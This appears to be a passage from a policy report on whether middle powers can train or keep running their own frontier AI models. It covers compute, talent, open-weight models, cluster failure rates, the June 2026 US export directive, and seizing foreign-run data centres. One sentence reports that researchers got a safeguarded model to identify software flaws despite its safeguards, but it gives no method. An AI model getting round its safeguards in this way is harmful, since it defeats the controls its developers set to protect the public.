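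Some governments will refuse, at least for their armed forces and power grids, and they have a strong case for a fallback. They could still start from an American or French open-weight model and train it further at home, which costs far less than pretraining. Training from scratch makes more sense if a government expects good open-weight models to become scarce, because by then it would be too late to start learning how.

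## What a country needs besides chips

Meta and xAI own some of the world's largest stocks of AI chips, but both have trailed Anthropic and OpenAI. Chinese developers have far fewer chips but have stayed within months of the leaders. Much of the difference comes from things a government can't buy along with chips, such as unpublished methods and people who have used them.

### Meta and xAI

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and Meta is the only one that isn't a major cloud company, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Meta can therefore keep its chips for itself instead of renting them out. Even so, the Llama 4 models it released in April 2025 did badly, scoring just 18 and 13 on Artificial Analysis's index, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*.

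Abecassis and colleagues think Meta fell behind partly because it had too few leading researchers. Meta seems to have reached the same conclusion. Kahn (2026) reports in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* that Meta created a new research unit in 2025 and spent billions of dollars to staff and equip it. Over nine months Meta rebuilt its pretraining, changing the model's design, how the software adjusts parameters and the choice of data. It released the resulting model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. According to VentureBeat, Meta reports that Muse Spark's reasoning took less than a tenth of the computation that Llama 4 Maverick needed. If that is right, better methods helped Meta as much as ten times the chips would have.

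Muse Spark still didn't catch the leaders. Artificial Analysis thought it closed the gap in a single release, but it was weak at agent tasks, where a model works through many steps by itself. On a test of professional work with chess-style ratings, it scored 1,427 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1,648, which on the usual chess scale means Claude would win about 78% of comparisons. Fortune (2026) reports that a July update still trailed Anthropic's and OpenAI's flagship models on a coding test. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* suggests that Muse Spark could count as a step backwards for Meta relative to its rivals.

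xAI, now SpaceXAI, had no trouble training at scale, since its Grok 4 took about 5×10^26 FLOP in 2025. But in May 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, to Anthropic. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) puts the site at more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If each is at least as fast as an H100, they could finish another 5×10^26 FLOP run in about two months. SpaceX, the parent company, told investors that the deal earned money from "unused compute capacity", according to Westfield's *Anthropic will pay xAI $1.25 billion per month for compute* (2026). xAI kept the larger Colossus 2 for its own models, so it hasn't given up. Still, a lab that was short of chips and full of promising ideas would hardly have had 220,000 to spare.

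A government that hopes to rent chips at short notice could also face high prices. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or about $68,000 per chip per year. That is more than four times the $15,000 per H100-equivalent that OpenAI paid in 2025, and only part of the difference can be because some of the chips are faster than H100s. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, which is just long enough to finish a 90-day training run.

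### How Chinese developers keep up

Dan Wang estimates in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American labs lead Chinese ones by six to nine months and have roughly seven times as much computing power behind them. Epoch AI similarly puts the average lag at seven months, as TIME reports, and its estimates of each country's computing power give a ratio of about seven.

The lag is so short partly because a shortage of chips does more damage to an industry than to a single model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares chips to production lines. A company with only a few lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many of them or try out many new ones. Similarly, a Chinese lab can gather enough chips for a final training run but then has fewer left for experiments and users. Another reason, according to TIME, is distillation, which means training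 a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chan (2026) testified to a US House committee that scarcity has also pushed Chinese companies to work on efficiency.

This is good news for a middle power that wants to stay a year behind the leaders (goal B), but China is short of chips only compared with the United States. A tenth of the world's total is around 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about 35 times what South Korea's government had secured by November 2026. China also has several large, competing AI companies and a huge home market. Even so, SemiAnalysis considers its labs too short of computing power to reach the frontier.

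In December 2026, Zhu Wenjia, a senior member of ByteDance's AI research team, Seed, said the leading American labs had deeper research understanding, more engineering experience and more resources, according to Eastmoney's *字节Seed：未来国产算力可能会为大规模训练提供关键支撑* (2026). Zhu also said they get more valuable data from their users and are better at producing artificial training text. Most of these advantages have little to do with chips, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is far richer than any national lab in a middle power.

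### Unpublished methods

If recent progress has come mostly from better algorithms, as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks, a lab that knows those algorithms needs fewer chips to reach a given level of ability. If the leaders' methods become three times as efficient each year and a newcomer is using methods two years old, the newcomer needs nine times as much computation to train the same model. A run that takes a leader 32,000 H100s for 90 days would take the newcomer about 290,000 for the same 90 days. The faster algorithms improve, the more extra computation a lab using old methods needs to match the leaders.

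Secrecy would also raise the compute needed for goal A (matching the best models of late 2026), but the goal would remain feasible. The estimate of 2,000 H100-equivalents for the final run assumes that a country gets the full benefit of four years of better methods. If secrecy limited it to two years' worth, the run would take about 18,000, which Mistral's March 2026 order could still cover.

Researchers publish some methods, and outsiders can guess others by using the finished product. Zhu's example is the discovery that a model gives better answers if it spends more computation on reasoning first (test-time compute). Zhu says the leading labs had bet on this by the second half of 2024. Once such models are on sale, a competitor at least knows that the idea works.

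The quickest way to get unpublished methods is to hire people who know them. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage" in *The Moonshot* (2026). He argues that researchers who move between American labs carry so much knowledge that no secret lasts long. A national lab could learn methods the same way, but perhaps not for much longer, because the American labs increasingly isolate their teams from each other, so each recruit will know less of the whole.

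### Experienced staff

Inexperienced engineers get less out of their chips, as SK Telecom's low utilisation in training A.X K1 suggests. Engineers learn to keep a large cluster busy mainly by running one and seeing what breaks, and that is hard to do without the chips.

Salaries alone may not attract researchers. Wang explains that Chinese researchers move to the United States for more computing power and talented colleagues as well as higher pay. A new national lab starts with neither the computing power nor the colleagues. It also can't offer shares that might multiply in value, so Leicht expects it to pay in cash what American labs pay partly in stock, or $5–8 million a year for each senior researcher.

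Goal A needs a much smaller team. Mistral trained Large 4 with about 300 researchers. If each cost $1 million a year, a high figure for Europe, the team would cost $300 million a year. Renting 10,000 H100-equivalents, the basic allowance for goal A, would cost $150 million a year at OpenAI's 2025 price. People could well cost more than chips for a modest national programme, although most governments have described their plans in numbers of chips.

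### Training text, tasks and users

The internet no longer supplies all the text that leading labs use. ByteDance's Seed team estimates that these labs may pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, at least half of them written by models, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips, Shuns Shortcuts* (2026). Most of what a model writes isn't good enough to train on, so a lab might have to generate about 1,000 trillion tokens to get 100 trillion usable ones.

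That takes a great deal of computing power. Running a model takes roughly 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. For a model like Mistral Large 4, which uses 49 billion parameters at a time, the bill would be

2 × 49 billion × 1,000 trillion ≈ 10^26 FLOP

Training a model of the same size on all 200 trillion tokens would take only about 6×10^25 FLOP. Generating half of the text would therefore take more compute than training on all of it, though a lab can reuse the text for later models. A newcomer could avoid most of the compute for generating text by starting with public datasets and using a smaller model to generate the rest. It would still need to know which text to keep, which is where Zhu thinks the American labs are ahead.

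Reinforcement learning needs tasks as well as text. A good task has a score that the model can't get by cheating, and it is hard enough that some attempts fail, but not so hard that they all do. If every attempt gets the same score, the scores can't be used to reinforce the better ones. Mathematics problems and software are fairly easy to score automatically. For a tax return or a medical diagnosis, experts usually have to write the task and decide what counts as a good answer.

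Abecassis and colleagues think most of the data needed for frontier models is public, and that the expensive part is expert labelling, whose results companies keep to themselves. They see an opportunity for countries to share that cost, and some of those countries' companies might also contribute data. The shortage of expert labels seems one of the easier gaps to close with money, because doctors and engineers who could do the work are available everywhere. Feedback from millions of users is harder to replace. People who use a coding assistant all day show its developer where it fails, and a model that serves a few ministries will produce far less of that information.

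### AI systems that do research

AI agents now write and run much of the code at the leading labs. The Institute for Progress (2026), a think tank, finds empirical evidence that these labs are moving rapidly towards fully automated AI research.

Labs use their own best systems first and can refuse to sell them to a competitor. Leicht notes that by June 2026 Anthropic had limited the use of its most advanced models for developing other frontier models. He told Reed (2026) that researchers who moved from an American lab to a European one without coding agents would be "a lot slower".

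Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which research progress depends on labour to the power 0.55, gives a sense of how much slower a lab without agents would progress. If agents tripled a leading lab's effective labour, a national lab with the same number of people and chips but no agents would progress at about 55% of the leader's speed. In practice, the national lab could run an open-weight coding model on its own chips. Its disadvantage would then be the difference between that model and the ones the leaders keep for themselves, and it would grow if the leaders' agents helped build successors that were better at research.

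This matters less for goal A, because the target is fixed and the free AI agents of 2030 will probably be better than the best ones of 2026. It could be decisive for goals B and C.

### Starting from an open-weight model

A country could avoid much of this by downloading a finished model and training it further. Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, is one of the largest candidates. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale* (2026).

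The main saving is in pretraining. Suppose K3 uses about 140 billion parameters for each token, the same share of its total as Mistral Large 4, and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining would have taken about 2.5×10^25 FLOP. Training it on another trillion tokens, for example of Korean text and government documents, would take about 8×10^23. The 1,000 B200s that South Korea lends each team in its contest could do this in eleven days, but would need more than ten months for the original pretraining. The country would also benefit from Moonshot's data and failed experiments without paying for them. However, K3 is awkward to handle because its parameters fill the memory of 35 H100s even in 8-bit form.

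Many governments already build on other developers' models. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of CNAS's index, counts 50 state-backed language-model projects as of January 2026. Forty disclose how they build their models, and 23 of those start at least partly from someone else's. Of the 36 disclosed uses of a base model, 14 involve Meta's Llama, 7 Mistral's models and 5 Alibaba's Qwen.

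Moonshot can't take back a copy of K3 that a government has downloaded, but the government still can't check everything that went into the training data, and it has to accept the licence. Llama's licence, for example, prohibits most military uses, as Abecassis and colleagues point out. The government also depends on a developer releasing the next model openly. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has said that Muse Spark in its current form is "not suitable for open sourcing", so Llama, the most popular family of base models, may have no open successor at the frontier.

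Distillation creates a similar dependence, because a lab needs access to a stronger model to copy its answers. Yicai Global reports that Seed decided against it, even though Zhu considers it the easiest way to produce a strong model within months. Future models may reason in internal numbers instead of readable text, which would leave less to copy. Zhu also worries that trillions of copied tokens would hide mistakes in pretraining, because the team couldn't tell from a high final score whether its own work was good.

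Further training of K3 should therefore count as independent use of a model but not as independent training of a frontier model. A government that did it on its own chips could carry on after a cut-off, which may be all it needs. But the model's general ability would come mostly from Moonshot, and if Moonshot stopped releasing models, the country would still not know how to make the next one. A country can start by further training someone else's model and later train its own. In September 2025 MBZUAI and G42 in the UAE released K2 Think, built on Qwen, and four months later they had a successor built on MBZUAI's own base model.

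### 87 researchers and $500 billion

Abecassis and colleagues, who want middle powers to build frontier models together, report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They believe a well-funded project with an inspiring purpose could "call home" many of them.

The 87 come from Google Scholar's list of the most-cited people who use the label "machine learning", as of 25 October 2025. A researcher counts if either their origin or their current employer is outside the two countries. Someone who left France for California twenty years ago would therefore count, and the figure doesn't show how many of the 87 work at French labs now. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument, stretches the figure further by listing "a majority of the world's top researchers" among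 the resources these countries already have.

Citations are also a poor measure of the relevant skills. They favour people who published influential papers years ago, while an engineer who has spent three years keeping 100,000 chips busy at OpenAI may have published nothing. The number is decent evidence that many famous researchers have ties abroad, which could help a new lab recruit a respected leader, but we can infer little from it about the few hundred engineers who would have to follow.

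Leicht estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. The price is for a coalition of democracies, probably the EU, Canada and Australia to begin with, because he thinks no single country could pay it or withstand American pressure alone. It breaks down as follows:

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips and their data centres | $275–300 billion |
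| Payments to keep voters and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying about half of the coalition's existing AI sector | $25 billion |
| Renting chips and taking over public supercomputers at the start | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

Leicht warns that the numbers might be "off by a lot", and some look too high. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for Stargate UAE, the plan's 5–6 gigawatts would cost about $190–230 billion. Leicht adds a premium for inexperience and for buying in a contested market. The staff budget includes $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at $5–8 million a year they would cost less than $5 billion. Just over a fifth of the total is for political payments and company takeovers, which are not directly connected with training. Without them,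 the project would cost a little under $400 billion. But Leicht told Reed that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion.

Even a much lower total would far exceed the costs that Abecassis and colleagues project for 2028, which are $6.6 billion for a leading training run and $20.6 billion for the cluster it needs. But their figures cover one run and one cluster, while Leicht's estimate covers a whole company for four years, with enough chips for all its experiments. The goals differ too. Leicht's 3 million chips are equivalent to about 7 million H100s, slightly more than the final run for goal C (matching the leaders of 2030) would take if the leaders' runs grow slowly. His $500 billion is a plausible price for goal C but is almost irrelevant to goal A.

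Leicht would reply that goal A isn't worth pursuing. If Washington restricts access to the best models, a weaker one won't make up for the loss, and other countries will find it harder to copy models they can't study. A country can import the best models if Washington allows it. This reply leaves out a third possibility, that access stays open for years and then closes. A country that had used those years to learn to train its own models would then be better off than one that had only imported them, at least for the many tasks that don't need the latest model.

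Leicht's other objection, in *Import Imperatives*, is harder to answer. He argues that a national lab that hopes to reach the frontier can fail very slowly. Meanwhile, ministers hear that the project is going well and put off negotiating access to foreign models. They may also push hospitals and companies to use the domestic product when a better one is available. He would still keep a company like Mistral going as a joint fallback for European allies, provided it gets only limited support and nobody expects it to catch up.

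## What a government could keep running after a cut-off

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped the rest of the world from using two of Anthropic's models, and Americans lost access too. The order concerned finished models, so it is only indirect evidence about a chip cut-off. A government in the middle of a training run also has to worry that a supplier could stop sending chips and parts for a cluster the country owns, or that the foreign company running a site could stop operating it.

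### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable, which has strong safeguards, for general use and gave Mythos only to a few approved partners for defence against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite the safeguards, and the government learned of it.

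The letter reached Anthropic on 12 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws, but it complied and switched both models off for everyone. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud division to revoke access for "all users in all regions", so customers would have lost the models even if the servers were in their own country.

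Access came back in stages:

- On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the partners at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.
- On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models.
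- On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable worldwide. It was still negotiating with the government over Mythos for foreign partners.

Allies got no early exemption from the department's letter, and Woodward and Rogoyski add that the department acted without published criteria. Graylin and Rosenwasser, writing in Lawfare, call the letter the first American export control on an AI model rather than on chips. Its legal basis was also doubtful, because the department had not previously treated remote use of software as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, and withdrawing the letter didn't settle whether the department has this power.

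The order overshadowed a G7 summit in France the following week. President Macron called it "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI, Newsday (2026) reports. He also looked for a way to get the models to Europe through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). In *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, Nolan (2026) reports that former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Nolan also reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

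The directive would not have affected a lab in Paris training on its own chips that week, so it is weak evidence about nationally owned compute. It is much stronger evidence about hosted compute, because it shows how an American company behaves when its government sends an order the company considers mistaken. The operator of a cluster in Abu Dhabi or Ulsan would probably obey a similar letter within hours.

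An interruption as short as June's would do little harm to a training run, because the lab could restart from a saved copy and finish less than three weeks late. A year-long crisis would be harder to withstand.

### When chips and parts stop arriving

If a national company owns and operates a cluster and the United States bans all further chips, spare parts, software updates and technical support, the installed chips will keep working, provided nobody can disable them remotely. How long they remain useful depends mostly on how fast they break and how well the staff cope without outside help.

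Large clusters fail often. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a failure occurred about every 2.78 hours on the 16,384 H100s that trained Meta's Llama 3 model. Many of these failures need only a restart, so the failure rate is a poor guide to how many chips a cluster loses for good.

Published rates of hardware failure vary widely. Shilov, writing for Tom's Hardware, calculates from Meta's run that about 9% of the chips would fail in a year. This probably overstates permanent losses, because it counts interruptions after which some of the chips would have worked again. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from failures, cites IBM's much higher figure of 2–5% a month for hardware failures in its AI clusters. Many of those failures needed repair by the vendor.

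The table applies these rates to a cluster where nobody repairs or replaces anything.

| Failure rate | Still working after 90 days | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a year (Meta) | 98% | 91% | 83% |
| 2% a month (IBM, low) | 94% | 78% | 62% |
| 5% a month (IBM, high) | 86% | 54% | 29% |

Even at the worst rate, a run planned for 90 days would take about 98 days. Another run of the same size could start up to seventeen months after the cut-off and still finish within the nine-month limit. At a rate of 2% a month, it could start up to about four years after the cut-off. Engineers can extend these periods by reusing working parts from broken servers.

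Losing the supplier's engineers could delay training more than losing chips would. Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance kept a three-month run on 9,600 chips productive for 97% of the time, but it had standby machines, normal supplies and a very experienced team. *ReviveMoE* cites a review finding that Meta spent 56% of its training time dealing with failures on an earlier model, OPT-175B. Meta used only 992 chips for that model, and *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) counts more than 105 restarts. If a cut-off reduced productive time from ByteDance's 97% to Meta's 44%, a 90-day run would take about 200 days, which is still within the limit.

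Some faults are also hard to find. A damaged chip can produce wrong numbers without any error message, and because the chips combine their results, a single faulty chip can spoil the whole model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites Google's estimate that such errors occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. ByteDance's engineers once needed more than eight hours of tests to find the faulty machines. Without the manufacturer's help, a less experienced team might take days, or miss the fault until the model started to get worse.

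A stock of spares would solve much of this. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that the average server with AI chips in a university system in Illinois was available 99.5% of the time, which means that five of every 1,000 servers were out of action at any moment. The paper estimates that larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity. For a cluster the size of Mistral's March order (13,800 chips), that is roughly 700–2,800 extra chips, costing about $40–170 million. A lab could use most of them for experiments until it needed them as replacements. Network equipment is less of a worry. At Alibaba, 0.051% of the switches that connect servers had a critical error or crashed each month, so a cluster with 1,000 of them would have about one such failure every two months.

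Losing software updates would matter least in the first months. A lab could finish a training run on the version it already has, and much of the software that changes during a run is the lab's own. Security holes would stay open, so it would be wise to isolate the cluster from the internet.

### How fast the cluster falls behind

Epoch AI looked at when developers stop using each type of chip for the largest training runs. For chips since Nvidia's V100, the last model from such a run came out a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. On that pattern, a country that installs chips a year after their release would have about three years to train frontier models on them.

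Companies retire chips mostly for economic reasons. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that where electricity is limited, a new chip can earn several times as much from the same power, so running the old one loses money. An analyst quoted in Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* expects chips to lose 85–90% of their market value within three or four years. These reasons matter little to a government that can't buy newer chips, and old chips can physically last longer than that. Goedecke, a software engineer, points to the American supercomputer Summit, which ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, apparently without replacing them all.

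The bigger problem is that the leaders' training runs keep growing. If they grow by 2.5× a year, a cluster that could match a leading run at the start of a cut-off could manage only 40% of one a year later. If the cluster also lost 2% of its capacity to failures each month, it could manage 31% after one year and about 10% after two. Goal B (staying a year behind the leaders) would soon be out of reach.

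For goal A (matching the best models of late 2026), the cluster would become more useful. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and 78% of the chips survive the first year, by the end of that year the cluster could do more than twice as much effective training as on the day of the cut-off. The real gain would be smaller because the lab would have to learn the new methods from published work.

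### Taking over a foreign-run site

In the second crisis, a foreign company runs the site and the host government takes it over. All five main countries have some legal power to do this, but their laws differ in what they cover.

| Country | Main power | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | The constitution lets the state take private property for the public benefit | The state needs a basis in law and must pay just compensation |
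| Saudi Arabia | The Basic Law allows the same in the public interest, and the king can take urgent measures in an emergency | The state must pay fair compensation |
| France | Under the Defence Code, a cabinet decree can requisition people, goods and services | There must be a serious threat, for example to the population or to activities essential to the nation |
| India | A 1952 law covers land and buildings, and a 2023 law lets the government take temporary possession of telecom networks in an emergency | Neither law clearly covers AI chips |
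| South Korea | The Requisition Act covers land, goods and facilities for military operations | It applies in war or a comparable emergency |

France has the broadest powers in written law, because it can requisition people and services as well as machines. It could order an operator's staff in France to keep working, but not their colleagues in Seattle. India would probably need a new law or a broad interpretation of an existing one. In the Gulf, the courts are unlikely to block a determined ruler. Governments could justify using any of these powers for a training run much more easily in a war than in a trade dispute.

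Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that even close allies may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations. But a host government could then order an American operator to continue while Washington orders it to stop. Anthropic's response in June suggests the operator would follow Washington's order.

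Getting the legal authority to take over a data centre is probably easier than running it afterwards. Soldiers could seize the building within hours, but that wouldn't enable the government to start a training run. The operator holds the administrator credentials and can revoke other people's access from abroad. It will normally have encrypted its data, and may keep the keys in another country. The software that assigns work to thousands of chips may depend on the operator's own cloud services. The people who know how the cluster fits together also work for the operator, and if they leave, even a willing local team would have to learn an unfamiliar system while it is breaking down.

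Some data-centre software already needs a valid licence, and a manufacturer could build similar checks into the chips themselves. In 2025 members of the US Congress proposed requiring exported chips to verify their location. Nvidia said that year that its chips had no "kill switch" and shouldn't have one. A location check need not stop a chip from working, but a future design could disable chips that fail it. This would threaten even nationally owned clusters, so a buyer has good reason to ask about it before signing a contract.

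A country with its own experienced operators, such as South Korea or France, might get part of a foreign-run site working, but it would lose months and could still fail.

### Who has more to lose

A government that seized a site would risk its future supply of chips. The Commerce Department could add the body responsible to its Entity List, as it did with Huawei in 2019, and exporters would then need a licence to send it American technology. Because American rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, the government could not buy comparable ones elsewhere. Other foreign companies would be more reluctant to invest. The government would gain at best one ageing cluster and lose the supplies it needs for goals B and C. The UAE, France and South Korea have or expect enough chips of their own for goal A, so seizing a site would gain them little.

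The supplier's side also has something to lose. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If the UAE cut the power to the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, the lost business would be about $400 million a month. They compare a country or bloc that hosts much of the world's computing power to the members of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They think even a single-digit percentage of world supply would be enough to inflict real costs if the host could credibly take it offline.

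The comparison with oil seems to overstate the threat for now. Stargate UAE's first phase would provide only about 1.5% of the earlier world total of 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and its operators could serve many of their users from elsewhere. The threat would be more serious if the Gulf completed several gigawatt-scale campuses.

Gulf investors also supply capital to American AI companies, and South Korea supplies most of the high-bandwidth memory those companies use. Like a memory embargo, a threat to withhold investment works better in negotiations than in an emergency, because investors can refuse to provide new funding but can't easily take back what they have already invested. All these forms of leverage might persuade Washington to restore supplies, but they wouldn't enable a country to train a model in the meantime.

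Many people expect a supplier to hesitate before cutting off an ally, because customers would leave. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the June ban sent European and Asian customers looking for less erratic suppliers and that the damage will be hard to repair. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI, though Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing could restrict its companies' future models too. They also note that the United States kept the ability to deny civilian GPS signals in a crisis. That possibility alone helped persuade its European allies to pay for their own satellite navigation system, Galileo.

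The quick reversal in June fits this view. But officials had been worried about hackers, and nothing suggests that they meant to punish Europe or Japan. Allies lost access because the order covered every foreigner and Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A supplier's reluctance protects an ally only from a cut-off that officials have considered carefully. Short interruptions, caused by haste or by a dispute about something else, therefore seem much more likely than a deliberate ban lasting years. National ownership protects well against short interruptions, and a stock of spares would help during a long ban.

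### How much a government could command

The commandable share below is the part of a site's normal computing output that a government could use for its own 90-day run against the wishes of the foreign supplier or operator. No government seems to have taken over a large AI cluster, so the figures for foreign-run sites are guesses.

| Type of site | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| National owner and operator, no foreign tenants | 40% | 95% |
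| National owner and operator, foreign tenants on half the chips | 20% | 95% |
| National owner, foreign operator | 0% | 25% |
| Foreign owner and operator | 0% | 10% |
| Chips rented in another country | 0% | 0% |

For the first type of site, the low figure assumes the worst rates above, with 5% of the chips failing each month and the team losing as much time as Meta did on OPT-175B. The high figure assumes few failures, enough spares and experienced staff. Both assume that the government can displace domestic customers and that nobody can disable the chips remotely. If the supplier could disable them, the low figure would be zero.

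Where foreign tenants have reserved half the chips, the low figure applies if the government honours their contracts and the high figure applies if it breaks them. The government could break them without losing the people or credentials that keep the cluster running.

The low figures for foreign-run sites assume that a takeover fails. At a nationally owned site with a foreign operator, the high figure assumes that local engineers get half the chips working and keep them productive half as much of the time as normal. Where the foreign company also owns the chips, the high figure assumes they manage only a fifth, because they would start with less documentation and fewer people who know the site. In both cases, the training run would begin months after the takeover.

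A host government could bargain for a tenth of a foreign company's campus before the chips arrive. It could then command about 4–9.5% of the whole site's output, which is close to the best it could expect from seizing the entire campus, and it would keep its supplier.
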